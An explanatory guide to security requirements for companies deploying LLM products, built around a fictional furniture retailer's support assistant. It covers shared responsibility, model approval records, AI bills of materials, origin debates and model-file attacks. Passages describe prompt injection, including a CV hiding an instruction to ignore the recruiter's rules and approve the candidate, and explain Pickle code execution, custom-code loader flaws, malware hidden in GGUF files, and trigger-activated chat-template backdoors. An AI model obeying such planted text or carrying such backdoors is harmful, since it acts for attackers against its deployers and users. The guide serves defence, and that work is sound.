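# Security engineering requirements for organisations that deploy LLM products

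## The parts of an LLM product and who is responsible for them

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. An LLM product, such as a customer-support assistant or a tool that searches a company's contracts, is ordinary software with an LLM inside it. The developer is the organisation that trained the model, and the deployer, usually a different company, is the organisation that puts the model into the product. The deployer has all the security work of ordinary software and more, because it relies on a component that it did not build and cannot inspect line by line, and gives that component text from strangers.

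The *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, a preliminary draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has a broad scope that includes AI systems, their supply chains, and the other systems and data they rely on (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025).

A deployer can get a model in two ways. A hosted model runs on a provider's machines, and the deployer calls it over the network. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, which are the billions of numbers that training produced, and run the model on their own machines. A product can use both. For example, an online furniture retailer might have a support assistant on its website that answers questions about deliveries and returns, looks up orders, and can issue refunds of up to €50. The assistant normally calls a hosted model, but when the provider has an outage,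 it falls back to a smaller open-weight model that the retailer runs on its own servers.

### One request, from question to answer

A customer messages a retailer's assistant to say that a table arrived with a cracked leg and to ask for a partial refund. The message goes to the application, which is the retailer's own code. The application identifies the customer and places a system prompt before the message, with standing instructions on tone, policy and what the assistant may offer. It then searches the returns policy and old support tickets for relevant passages and adds those too.

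The application sends the whole bundle to the gateway, the service that all model calls pass through. The retailer uses the gateway to check which application is calling, apply limits and keep a log. The gateway then forwards the text to the hosted model or the fallback. The model returns either a reply or a request to use a tool, such as the order database. If it returns a tool request, the application runs the tool, adds the result to the text and calls the model again, repeating this until there is an answer to show the customer.

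The assistant is an agent because it acts through tools. Even a tool that issues €50 refunds changes the security problem, although NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes agents as more capable systems that plan and act towards complex goals with limited human supervision.

An attacker who can only type into the chat box can still do some damage. The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, describes a customer who talked a car dealership's chatbot into agreeing to sell a 2024 Chevy Tahoe for $1. An attacker can also run up the bill by sending long, expensive requests.

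An attacker gains more by controlling the application. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026) gives the example of a retail site that embeds another company's chatbot through an external script. Anyone who tampers with that script can run code on the retailer's pages without breaking into its servers. *LLM in the Middle* (2025) describes an attacker who takes apart an app on a user's device and finds the key that the app uses to call the model. The attacker can then make calls in the app owner's name and at the owner's expense. This is one reason to keep the provider's key in the gateway and out of anything that customers install.

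The functions that make the gateway useful also make it a valuable target. Someone who controls it can read every conversation, lift the limits, send traffic to a different model and edit the log afterwards.

LLM products differ most from older software in their use of retrieved documents. Prompt injection is text in a model's input, often in a document, that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C describes a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. One candidate, without touching the recruiter's system, hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate for interview. In the retailer's case, an attacker could put instructions in a support ticket, which the assistant retrieves days later while helping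 somebody else.

Prompt injection is harder to fix than SQL injection, an older attack in which text from a web form ends up running as a database command. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by marking input as data, which the database engine will then never execute. A model receives instructions and data as one run of text, with no such marking, and predicts what follows. David C therefore doubts that anyone will ever fully fix prompt injection, and advises designers to assume that an attacker who gets text into the prompt can use any tool the model can use.

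The tools an LLM can call determine how much damage an attack can do. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, point out that the same string can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent with permission to write to a database. The retailer's refund system therefore has to enforce the €50 limit, because an attacker's input may override a limit stated only in the system prompt. Tool results are also added to the prompt, so an attacker who can write to a delivery note in the order database can use it to insert instructions.

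An attacker who controls the model can influence every answer and every tool request. The attacker would normally have to break into the provider to control a hosted model, but tampering with a file may be enough to control an open-weight one.

The final answer counts as the retailer's own statement. CoSAI cites a Canadian ruling that made an airline pay a customer $812.02 after the airline's chatbot misstated its bereavement policy.

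### One model file, from developer to server

A model file is any file that a machine needs to load a model. The largest files hold the weights. Others hold the configuration, the tokenizer (which cuts text into fragments), and the chat template, a short program that turns a conversation into the exact text the model reads. Some models also come with extra Python code. *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (2025) counts both the weights and the configuration files among a model's core artifacts. This is sensible because a deployer that checks only the weights could miss problems in the other files.

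The developer uploads these files to a model hub, a public model-sharing site such as Hugging Face. The retailer downloads them to an isolated machine, checks them, and copies them into its model registry, the internal store from which its servers fetch approved model files. In joint guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate (2025) and agencies from seven other countries recommend that a registry hold specific versions that the organisation has verified, tested and approved. Finally, a server loads the files and starts answering requests.

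An attacker at the developer's end, or one who has poisoned the training data, can plant a backdoor that leaves the model behaving normally until a particular trigger appears in its input. Later checks may not catch this. A matching hash, a short fingerprint that changes if a file changes, only shows that the retailer has the same file the developer published.

Attackers can exploit the trust attached to a model's name on a hub such as Hugging Face. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, calls one version of this "Model Namespace Reuse". Software often fetches a model by account name and model name. If the owner deletes the account, somebody else may be able to register the same name, and the software will then fetch the new owner's files. SecurityWeek reported that the researchers demonstrated this against Google's Vertex AI, a cloud service that can deploy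 models straight from Hugging Face. They registered the name of a deleted account whose model Vertex AI still listed as verified, and put code in the model that opened a connection back to them. When Vertex AI deployed the model, they gained access to the environment serving it. A model's listing in a large cloud provider's catalogue is therefore weak evidence that its files are the ones somebody once checked.

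Hubs do some checking of their own. According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, the company scans every file with an antivirus program at each upload. It also inspects files in Pickle, a Python storage format whose files are programs that run when loaded. But according to Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning*, this inspection is not foolproof, and users are responsible for deciding whether a file is safe.

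The retailer is responsible for the last two stops, the registry and the servers. An attacker who can write to the registry can replace an approved file, and every server will load the replacement under the old approval. Malicious code on a server can read the customer conversations there and use any passwords or network connections the server has.

### Who does what

dri.es' *Responsibility follows control* observes that the provider of a closed hosted model keeps the weights private, controls access and decides when to update. When the weights are open, several parties can divide those roles, and a deployer that runs the model itself takes over most of them. The table applies CoSAI's division of duties to the retailer's two models.

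| Duty | Hosted model | Open-weight model on the deployer's machines |
|---|---|---|
| Protect the weights and patch the serving software | Provider | Deployer |
| Decide when the model version changes | Provider | Deployer |
| Train safe behaviour into the model | Provider | Developer |
| Filter and monitor inputs and outputs | Provider supplies basic filters, deployer adds its own | Deployer |
| Choose and evaluate the model | Deployer | Deployer |
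| Write the system prompt and answer for user input | Deployer | Deployer |
| Look after retrieved documents | Shared | Deployer |
| Decide which staff, customers and applications get access | Deployer | Deployer |

The deployer is responsible for a fair amount in both columns. Microsoft, which sells hosted models, likewise tells customers that they remain responsible for usage policies, review processes and access management in every type of deployment.

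CoSAI's central rule is that each component should have exactly one accountable party. CoSAI breaks this rule fairly often in its own tables, for example by marking retrieved documents as "shared". The retailer has to settle such cases itself. For instance, if the provider also stores the searchable copy of the documents, the provider could be accountable for keeping other customers out of it, and the retailer for what goes into it. The Australian Signals Directorate advises writing the division of responsibilities into the contract.

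CoSAI works through an incident that could easily happen to the retailer: a prompt injection gets past a support chatbot's safeguards and exposes personal data from a connected database. It divides accountability four ways:

- The model provider answers for the model's susceptibility and for documenting known weaknesses.
- The platform provider answers for isolation between customers.
- The application developer answers for input checks and for the access controls that should have kept the chatbot away from the data.
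- The deploying organisation answers for classifying the data, deciding what the chatbot could reach, and having an incident plan.

The retailer writes its own application, so it holds two of these roles when it uses the hosted model. It holds three when the fallback is running. The fourth then belongs to a developer with whom the retailer probably has no contract beyond a licence.

Microsoft recommends that organisations start with finished AI products, move to hosted models if those don't fit, and build custom models only with deep in-house expertise. Microsoft sells finished products, but it is right that they leave the customer with less work. They also make the customer dependent on one supplier, which is why the retailer has a fallback. Other options fall in between, such as products that customers run themselves. Aleph Alpha's *Shared responsibility model* covers one of these, for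 which the company provides the software and the customer is responsible for the infrastructure and its configuration. LiteLLM's *Shared Responsibility Model* divides responsibility for a self-hosted gateway similarly, with LiteLLM supplying security patches and the customer keeping the gateway running.

The fallback model needs the same checks as the main model, even though it handles a small fraction of the traffic. It may sit idle for weeks, so its faults can go unnoticed, and an attacker who uses up the retailer's allowance with the provider may be able to force customers onto it.

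### What the security team does

The deployer is responsible for seven functions. Most of them have a counterpart in ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a standard from one of Europe's official standards bodies.

- Approve: decide which models the firm may use and for what. A governance service, an internal system, records these decisions and passes them to the gateway and the registry, which enforce them. ETSI requires an inventory of assets and their connections.
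- Scan: run a model scanner, a tool that looks for harmful content in model files, before any machine loads them. The Australian Signals Directorate suggests such tools but cautions that their effectiveness is hard to verify.
- Verify: establish a file's provenance, meaning checkable evidence of who made it, from what and by what process. ETSI requires developers to publish hashes for this purpose.
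- Test: run the model and see how it behaves. Under ETSI's standard a deployer has to repeat evaluations on a released model that it intends to use, and can't just rely on the developer's scores.
- Control access: limit which people and applications can call a model, and what the model's tools can do.
- Keep available: set numerical targets for the models and for the checks. If the scanner goes down, either new models wait or unscanned ones get in.
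- Respond: keep logs, notice when something is wrong, contain it and restore a version known to be good.

### Laws, standards and recommendations

Several kinds of document set out these measures for deployers, and some are more binding than others. Legal requirements bind the retailer even if it hasn't agreed to them, and a court or regulator can impose consequences for breaking them. The airline owed its customer the $812.02 regardless of which AI standards it had adopted. The EU's AI Act is also legally binding, and its obligations depend on how risky the use is.

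A control in a standard is a specific measure, worded so that an assessor can ask for evidence of it. NIST keeps a large catalogue of controls, and organisations select and adapt the ones that suit their systems. A firm has to follow a standard only when something else, such as a contract, a regulator or a law, requires it to. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt ETSI's text as a national standard, but adoption does not make it law.

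ETSI uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. Deployers "shall" log system and user actions but only "should" analyse the logs, so a retailer could conform without anyone ever reading them. Deployers also "shall" test before deployment and "should" use independent testers.

The ETSI standard calls the deployer a "system operator" and counts anyone who adapts a model as a "developer". If the retailer retrains its fallback model on old support tickets, it also becomes a developer and takes on a developer's duties, including documenting the training data.

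Recommendations in papers and guidance documents are not binding. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list signed files and isolated loading among the defences against tampered models, and the Australian Signals Directorate tells organisations to set priorities from their own risk assessments. Such advice can be better than a standard's because its writers can respond to a new attack without waiting for a committee. The retailer has to judge the advice on the evidence and can drop any measure that turns out not to work.

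## Keeping an inventory and deciding which models may be used

The retailer's governance service turns requests to use a model into rules that the registry and gateway can apply. In a small firm, the service may be little more than a form, a database table and a weekly meeting.

Suppose the support team wants a new fallback model and has found Deskhand 8B, a fictional model. A Dutch start-up made it by retraining one of the Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba, then published it on Hugging Face.

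### From request to expiry

The support team's request should describe the model, who will talk to it, what data it will receive and which tools it will have. The request results in a draft record with a named owner. This step fails when nobody realises that a request is due. For example, staff who buy a help-desk product may not realise that they are also choosing the model inside it.

Next, the security team replaces the model's name with an exact version and the hashes of its files. A name isn't enough because the owner of a hub account can change the files behind it and, as Unit 42 showed, the account can pass to someone else. If the version field contains only "latest", the retailer's approval also covers future files that nobody has seen.

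The risk tier depends on how the model is used. The same Deskhand files would be low risk for sorting published product reviews and high risk in support, where the assistant reads customers' addresses and what it says can bind the retailer. The list of data and tools determines the tier, which sets how much evidence the reviewers need and who can sign. The owner has an incentive to understate the use, since a lower tier means less work. One remedy is to give the model access only to the data and tools on the list, so that the product won't work if the owner leaves out something it needs.

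For a high tier, the reviewers gather scan results, a signature check, behavioural tests, the licence and whatever the developer has published, which may be little. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released from 2025 through April 2026 against four evaluation approaches that they think such models need. One family met all four, and most met none. The retailer therefore has to produce much of the evidence itself or accept less of it, and should write down which it did. The evidence may also not apply to the files the retailer wants to run, for example if the start-up tested the full-size weights and the retailer wants a compressed version that behaves differently.

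The reviewers then approve, refuse or approve with conditions, and record who made the decision and why. For example, they could let Deskhand answer questions and look up orders on the condition that staff handle refunds. Reviewers can fail by approving everything or by taking so long that teams stop asking for approval.

An approval decision has no effect until the registry and the gateway enforce it. The governance service sends the registry the hashes of the files it may serve, and sends the gateway a list of which applications may call which models. A server that can download files directly from Hugging Face, or an application with its own API key for a provider, can bypass these controls and use a refused model.

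Every approval needs an end date and a list of changes that end it early, such as new files or a new tool. When an approval ends, the organisation either reviews the model again or shuts it down. If the approval for the retailer's fallback model lapses unnoticed, the gateway will first block the model during an outage, which is the only time the retailer needs it. Automatic renewal would prevent this but would also skip the review, so a reminder two months before the end date is better.

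### What the record holds

| Field | Entry for the fallback model |
|---|---|
| Use | Answers customers on the website when the hosted model is unavailable |
| Exact version | Deskhand 8B, compressed version, with the hub's identifier for that revision |
| File hashes | One for each file, including the configuration, tokenizer and chat template |
| Origin | Dutch start-up, working from a Qwen base model by Alibaba (China); downloaded from the start-up's Hugging Face account on 2 November 2026 |
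| Licence | Saved copies of the start-up's licence and of Alibaba's licence for the base model |
| Owner | Head of customer support |
| Data touched | Customers' messages, names, addresses and orders; returns policy; old support tickets |
| Tools granted | Order look-up, read only; no refunds |
| Fallback | Contact form and staff queue; about two weeks to move to another model |
| Tier and evidence | High; links to the scan report, signature check and behavioural tests |
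| Decision | Approved with conditions on 16 November 2026 by the head of security |
| Expiry | 16 May 2027, or any change to the files, data or tools |

The record for the hosted model would have no file hashes, because the retailer never sees the files. It should give the provider's most specific version name instead, and the retailer has to trust the provider about what runs under that name.

The licence field holds saved copies of the licences because terms can change between versions. In a joint report from November 2026, the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China warn that new licences for Chinese models require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

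An inventory can easily omit the time needed to replace each model, which is hard to work out in a hurry. DoorDash, the US food delivery company, told the two committees that replacing one Chinese model inside a larger system could take six months, but that it could drop most of its other Chinese models almost immediately, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

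The inventory's fields also need agreed definitions, because "model" might refer to a family, a version or one compressed file. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) includes the need for a consistent AI taxonomy among the themes of a January 2026 workshop on NIST's draft profile.

### Bills of materials for AI

A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the components in a program, with their versions and licences. An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) also covers models and datasets. In principle, the retailer could import an AIBOM to fill in much of its record automatically.

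The two main formats are CycloneDX and SPDX. CycloneDX, from the security non-profit OWASP, lists a model as a component and attaches a model card with fields for the model's task, architecture, datasets, performance figures and known limitations. SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, has an AI profile that describes a model as a package. Its fields include hyperparameters (the settings used in training), limitations, energy use, a safety risk assessment and whether training involved sensitive personal information. It lists datasets separately and uses a "trained on" link to connect a model to its data. Both formats can also record licences and file hashes.

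A tool can write an AIBOM during training or afterwards. AIBoMGen records the datasets, computing environment and file hashes during training, then signs the result (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026, *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*). A retailer can't use it for a model that somebody else has already trained, and would need something like OWASP's generator, which takes the name of a model on Hugging Face and fills in CycloneDX fields from its public page, metadata and configuration.

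Erfan and colleagues ran this generator on 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. The generator scores its own output out of 100. In each of five categories, it works out

category score = (fields present ÷ fields in the category) × category weight

and then adds up the five scores and deducts a penalty if too many important fields are missing.

| Category | Weight | Mean share of fields present |
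|---|---|---|
| Required fields | 20 | 100% |
| Metadata | 20 | 40% |
| Basic facts about the model | 20 | 82% |
| Model card | 30 | 20% |
| External references | 10 | 68% |

These averages add up to 57 points. The 5% penalty for lacking five or more important fields would bring the total to about 54, close to the mean score of 54.3 that Erfan and colleagues report. No model scored above 68.7.

Even a score of 54 overstates how complete the documentation is. The required fields include the AIBOM's own serial number and format version, which the generator supplies, so every model starts with 20 points. Two of the five metadata fields were present for almost every model and the other three for almost none, which looks more like a limit of the tool than the same omission by thousands of publishers.

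Individual fields are more useful for deciding whether to approve a model. About 73% of the AIBOMs gave a licence, 39% named a dataset and 25% gave hyperparameters. Nearly all had a description field, but only 211 had more than a placeholder in it.

The study measured whether each field was filled in and gives no error rate, so a publisher who names the wrong training data scores as well as one who names the right data. The researchers inspected 100 AIBOMs by hand, but only to confirm that they had copied the scores correctly. An AIBOM made from a public page is therefore a list of the publisher's claims. The retailer can itself compute the hashes and read the licence, but it can't check the datasets.

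Omitting the base model can matter even more. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its flagship Composer 2 model on one from China's Moonshot AI. According to IANS, this became public only after an independent developer identified the underlying model. The House chairmen want an AIBOM that would help buyers identify the models behind a product. The seller would have to supply it, because a tool that reads public pages can't find what the seller has left out.

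### Whether a model's country of origin should count

Deskhand's record lists two countries, and people disagree about whether the second should count against it. The House chairmen, both Republicans, compare Chinese models to telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE. US carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap and it worked, and Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen expect models to be harder to trace, since anyone can download one, adapt it, rename it and pass it on inside another product. They recommend barring Chinese-developed models from federal contract work and from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. Bot Mutiny, a small news site, adds in *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) that the federal bar would have a narrow waiver process.

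The risk that customer data will be sent to China depends mostly on where the model runs. According to IANS, the committees accept that running it in the United States substantially reduces this risk. Airbnb runs its customised Qwen models there, and they handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts.

Hosting a model locally does not change behaviour built into its weights. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, reports that agents based on models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek are 12 times more likely than their US counterparts to follow malicious instructions. This matters for an assistant that reads strangers' text, but the finding concerns one developer, and a deployer can test for the behaviour. According to Bot Mutiny, the committees also cite researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when prompts mentioned politically sensitive topics. This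 is harder to test for because the tester has to think of the topic first.

The case for using a model's origin as a criterion rests mainly on faults that tests can miss, like this one. If tests could find every fault, a deployer would learn more from them than from where the developer is based. The chairmen argue that Chinese models can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect. If they are right, the deployer is partly trusting whoever trained the model.

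Other evidence in the report matters little to a deployer choosing a model. It cost an estimated $4,400 to cut the refusal rate of the newest model from Zhipu, another Chinese developer, from about 95% to between 3% and 6%, but attackers can do that whether or not a furniture shop uses the model.

Opponents mostly object to the cost. Most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, according to *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026). In the ranking the committees consulted, the best American one came tenth, behind six Chinese models. *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that nearly 200 US start-ups asked the Trump administration in July 2026 for targeted safeguards instead of a broad ban. They said a ban would kill hundreds of companies and hand the market to Anthropic and OpenAI. Start-ups obviously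 benefit from cheap models, but the ranking suggests they are right about the shortage of alternatives.

In August, Chinese industry experts called the committees' inquiry politically driven in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (*US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash*, 2026). When the report came out in November, Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere did not immediately respond to Smalley's request for comment (*US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, 2026). Airbnb had already told Reuters that its AI activity "runs overwhelmingly on US-origin models" (*Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, Reuters via AsiaOne, 2026).

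It is also hard to say which models are Chinese. In the same story, the Canadian company Thomson Reuters described its version of Qwen as "substantially retrained". A ban on models published by Chinese companies would still allow Deskhand. Extending the ban to every model derived from a Chinese one would exclude both Deskhand and Thomson Reuters' version, but would require reliable records of which models each model was derived from.

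For most deployers, a model's origin is probably a better reason to raise its risk tier than to refuse it. Because Deskhand has a Chinese base model, a deployer would test it more, give it fewer tools and rehearse switching to another model. A supplier to the US government has a stronger reason to refuse, since it might have to remove the model later. Recording the origin is worthwhile in any case. AsiaOne reports that the Trump administration was considering making US companies disclose their use of Chinese models on their websites.

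### Finding models that nobody approved

An inventory covers only what people report. It can miss staff pasting customers' emails into a public chatbot, an engineer calling a provider's API with a personal key, or a supplier adding a model to a product that the retailer already uses.

To find unapproved hosted models, the retailer can compare its network logs with the gateway's log. Any traffic to a model provider that didn't pass through the gateway needs an explanation. Searching source code for providers' keys and checking expense claims for subscriptions will find some of the rest, but won't detect models used on an employee's own phone.

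Downloaded weights are harder to find because they produce no invoices. Airbnb and DoorDash told the House committees that they had paid nothing to any Chinese developer, so their supplier spending would not have revealed the models. The retailer can look for downloads from model hubs, large files in the usual weight formats, and servers that are unexpectedly busy. For models inside suppliers' products, it has to ask the supplier and write the answer into the contract.

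Figures for total use don't show how much of it is unapproved. Bot Mutiny reports that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads on the leading model hub in the year before the House report. AsiaOne reports that the three most popular models in October on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access, were Chinese. DoorDash counted 25 Chinese model families, but it included only those that it had authorised and that cost at least $5,000 to run, so the count would miss a cheaper model with access to customer records.

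Staff surveys give a closer estimate, but people may not admit to breaking a rule, and companies that sell detection tools have a reason to publish alarming numbers. The retailer can get a better figure by running an anonymous survey and comparing the answers with a month of network logs.

Central approval may itself lead employees to hide their use of models. An employee can open a chatbot in seconds. If approval takes six weeks, she may use one without telling anyone, and the retailer then has the same risk but no log of the use.

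The House cases are weak evidence on this point. Composer 2's base model was not publicly disclosed although US officials had not restricted such models, so firms can leave a model's origins undisclosed even when they have no ban to evade. DoorDash's engineers had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers, and the company had still authorised 25 model families. A fairly permissive process can apparently keep up with a lot of experimenting, but the count doesn't show how many models the engineers ran without asking for approval. A proper test would measure unapproved use in the same firm before and after approval became slower or stricter.

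The objection is plausible enough to act on anyway, because the remedies take little money or effort. The retailer can approve low-tier requests automatically on the same day, give engineers an isolated machine without customer data for trying out new models, and promise not to punish anyone who reports an unapproved model. It should also track the median time to a decision and the amount of unapproved traffic it finds. If both rise together, slow reviews may be causing some of the unapproved traffic.

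## How a model file can run code or carry hidden instructions

Before a server can use a model, a program called a loader has to read the model's files and rebuild the model in memory. An attacker who controls those files may be able to make the loader run code, which then has whatever access the loading machine has. An attacker can also leave the machine alone and add instructions to the text that the model reads. (Backdoors learned in training are a separate problem, because they sit in the weights themselves and need different tests.)

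The file format largely determines which of these attacks is possible. Pickle files and custom Python code are programs. GGUF and Safetensors files hold data, so loading one shouldn't run anything, but chat models in either format usually come with a chat template, which is also a program.

### Pickle

A Pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding Python objects. Python carries them out in order and keeps the work in progress on a stack, adding and removing items at the top. At the stop instruction, Python returns the top item, which for a model file is normally a table of named weights.

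Most instructions do routine work, such as putting numbers and text on the stack. Qin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DITTO*, single out three kinds that matter for security:

- Import fetches a function or other object from a Python module on the machine.
- Invoke takes a function and its arguments off the stack and calls the function.
- Alter changes an object that already exists, for example by adding an entry to a table.

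An ordinary model file uses all three. To rebuild one layer, it imports a function that makes tensors (blocks of numbers), puts the layer's shape and data on the stack, invokes the function, and alters the table of weights to include the result. A malicious file can follow the same steps but import a function that runs operating-system commands, so the invoke step runs the attacker's command. The rest of the file can still load a working model, so the user may not notice the attack.

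Qin and colleagues also found a less direct attack. Pickle lets a file refer to some objects by number, and Python looks up each number in a registry. A file can first change the registry so that a number used later in the file refers to a dangerous function. The import then loads that function without naming it.

All of this happens during loading, so a team that loads a model just to test it has already taken the risk. The file extension doesn't reliably show whether a file contains Pickle data, since machine-learning libraries often pack it inside ZIP or TAR archives. Restricted loaders, which allow only listed functions, block most of these attacks but also reject some harmless models.

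Most newly published models avoid Pickle. Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 Hugging Face repositories created from July 2025 to June 2026, each with more than 1,000 downloads a month, and found Pickle files in 929 of them (9.3%). A well-known publisher doesn't guarantee a safe format, since OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM are among those that published Pickle files. The most popular of these files is downloaded 7.2 million times a month.

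Older studies give much higher shares, probably in large part because they counted older models. Safetensors appeared in 2022, and many older repositories still have their original Pickle files. A study of the whole hub includes those repositories, but Qin and colleagues left them out. The share of files can also differ a lot from the share of repositories, because the 929 repositories held 9,544 Pickle files, about ten each. Counting by file extension would inflate the total a little, because 580 of the 10,125 files that Qin and colleagues suspected turned out not to need Pickle.

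The 9.3% figure therefore suits a team choosing a new model, but is probably too low for a team that inherited one from 2021. Repositories that offer Pickle may also offer the same weights in a safer format, so the share of models available only as Pickle could be lower. The retailer can probably refuse Pickle for its LLMs without losing much choice.

### Custom code and the switch that should stop it

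A model's configuration file names its architecture, and the loading library normally includes Python code for that architecture. A new or unusual model may need code that the library lacks. Its configuration can then name Python files in the model's own repository, which the library downloads and runs. That code can do anything the user running the loader can do.

Hugging Face's libraries have a setting called trust_remote_code, off by default, that controls whether a model's custom code can run. If a model requires custom code while the setting is off, the library should stop with an error showing where the user can read the code. In 2026 researchers published several flaws in this safeguard. The flaws affect transformers, the library for text models that the retailer would probably use, and diffusers, which loads image, video and audio models.

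| Flaw | Affected versions | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-4372 | transformers before 5.3.0 | A configuration field made the library fetch and run code from another repository |
| CVE-2026-5241 | transformers 5.2.0 | The loading path for one type of model overrode the switch |
| CVE-2026-80047 | transformers 4.49.0 to 5.8.1 | The library saved custom code to disk before asking permission |
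| CVE-2026-44827 | diffusers before 0.38.0 | The loader ran a custom-code file that the check overlooked |
| CVE-2026-45804 | diffusers before 0.38.0 | The repository could change between the check and the main download |
| CVE-2026-44513 | diffusers before 0.38.0 | The check missed code from a second repository or a local folder |

*FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026) traces all the diffusers flaws to one design mistake. When loading a model, the library first fetched the configuration and checked whether the model needed custom code. It then read the configuration again to determine which code to load, and ran that code without repeating the check. An attacker could therefore run custom code that the first phase missed but the second phase loaded.

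In the timing attack, CVE-2026-45804, the owner of a repository had about 0.3 seconds between the two requests to swap in a malicious configuration. A single swap would miss almost every downloader, but someone who kept changing a popular repository and changing it back would eventually catch a few. GCVE's *CVE-2026-45804* (2026) lists exploitation only as a proof of concept.

The local-folder flaw is more worrying for a deployer with a model registry. The check was part of downloading from the hub, so a server skipped it when loading a model from the deployer's own storage, even if the model had been moved there for safety. Version 0.38.0 runs the check when the code loads.

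CVE-2026-4372 was the most serious of the transformers flaws because loading a model normally could trigger it even with the switch off. SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code* (2026) reports that it worked even against organisations that followed Hugging Face's security guidance. Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection* limits the flaw to versions from 4.56.0 with an optional package called kernels installed, while INCIBE's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026) includes every version before 5.3.0. Pluto Security found the flaw and gives the more specific account, but upgrading fixes the problem whichever account is right.

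Hugging Face released the fixed version on 4 March 2026, but INCIBE dates the public record of the flaw to 24 May. A team that upgrades only when somebody announces a flaw would have run the vulnerable version for eleven weeks after the fix came out.

The other two transformers flaws in the table are narrower. OSV's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026) concerns only a model type called LightGlue. According to CERT/CC's *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk* (2026), CVE-2026-80047 saves code to disk but doesn't run it. However, the file stays there after the user refuses permission, and a later load that trusts the same folder might run it. CERT/CC knew of no patch on 1 September 2026.

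Turning the switch on after reading the code isn't entirely safe either. Zaban and Shani found that transformers could sometimes fetch a newer version of the code than the version it had checked. Unless the user has pinned a version, the library prints a warning and runs the new code.

The retailer should leave the switch off and assume that this protection will sometimes fail. It should also load the model on a machine without internet access, which can't fetch code from a second repository. This would have stopped CVE-2026-4372. Searching the model's folder for Python files catches code that arrived with the model. Deskhand is a retrained Qwen model, so it should load with the library's own code and its folder should contain no Python. If code does run, what it can reach depends on the machine. Jeremy Powell, the security chief at Sumo Logic, makes this point in Mascellino (2026), *Bugs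 in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, and recommends controls on outgoing traffic, separated networks and careful handling of credentials.

### GGUF and Safetensors

GGUF is a single-file format used mostly for compressed models that run on modest hardware. The file begins with a header and a metadata table, which holds settings, the tokenizer and the chat template. The rest of the file contains a table of each tensor's position and size, then padding, then the weights.

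Programs that run GGUF files, such as llama.cpp and LM Studio, read exactly the ranges that the tables point to and ignore the rest. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, explains how this leaves room at the end of the file for an entire program. The model loads and behaves as usual, and no warning appears. The hidden program can't start by itself, but it is now on the victim's disk, inside a file several gigabytes long. Anyone can check for it with a subtraction:

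unread bytes = file size − (start of the weights + end of the last tensor, counted from that start)

Anything more than a little padding needs an explanation.

Safetensors, which Hugging Face developed to replace Pickle, closes this gap. A Safetensors file starts with a list of its tensors and their positions, followed by the numbers. According to Düzgün, the loader rejects a file unless the listed tensors exactly fill the rest of it, so an attacker can't add a program at the end.

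An attacker can still hide data in a model's weights. Düzgün cites EvilModel, a 2021 study that wrote malware into the low bits of the weights, which affect the model's output least. A Safetensors file altered this way is still valid. Like a program at the end of a GGUF file, the hidden data does nothing until something else extracts and starts it.

Safetensors covers only the weights. The configuration, which can specify custom code to run, and the chat template are separate files. A rule that servers load only Safetensors weights is sensible and removes the Pickle problem, but it doesn't prevent attacks through those other files.

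### How a chat template adds text that nobody sees

A chat template joins the messages of a conversation into one text and adds markers that show where each message starts and whether it came from the system, the user or the assistant. Most templates are written in Jinja2, a small programming language with conditions and loops, and the template runs every time somebody calls the model.

Because the template writes the final text, it can also add to it. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, tested templates that do this only when the user's latest message contains a chosen trigger phrase. If T(m) is the text that the clean template makes from a conversation m, and p is the attacker's instruction, then the poisoned template T′ gives

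T′(m) = p followed by T(m), if the latest user message contains the trigger

T′(m) = T(m), otherwise

When the trigger phrase appears, the altered template inserts the instruction as a system message ahead of the deployer's own system prompt. The change takes fewer than ten lines, in templates that can run to hundreds, and does not alter the weights. Without the phrase, the model receives the same text as before, so ordinary testing won't reveal the change unless a tester happens to use the phrase.

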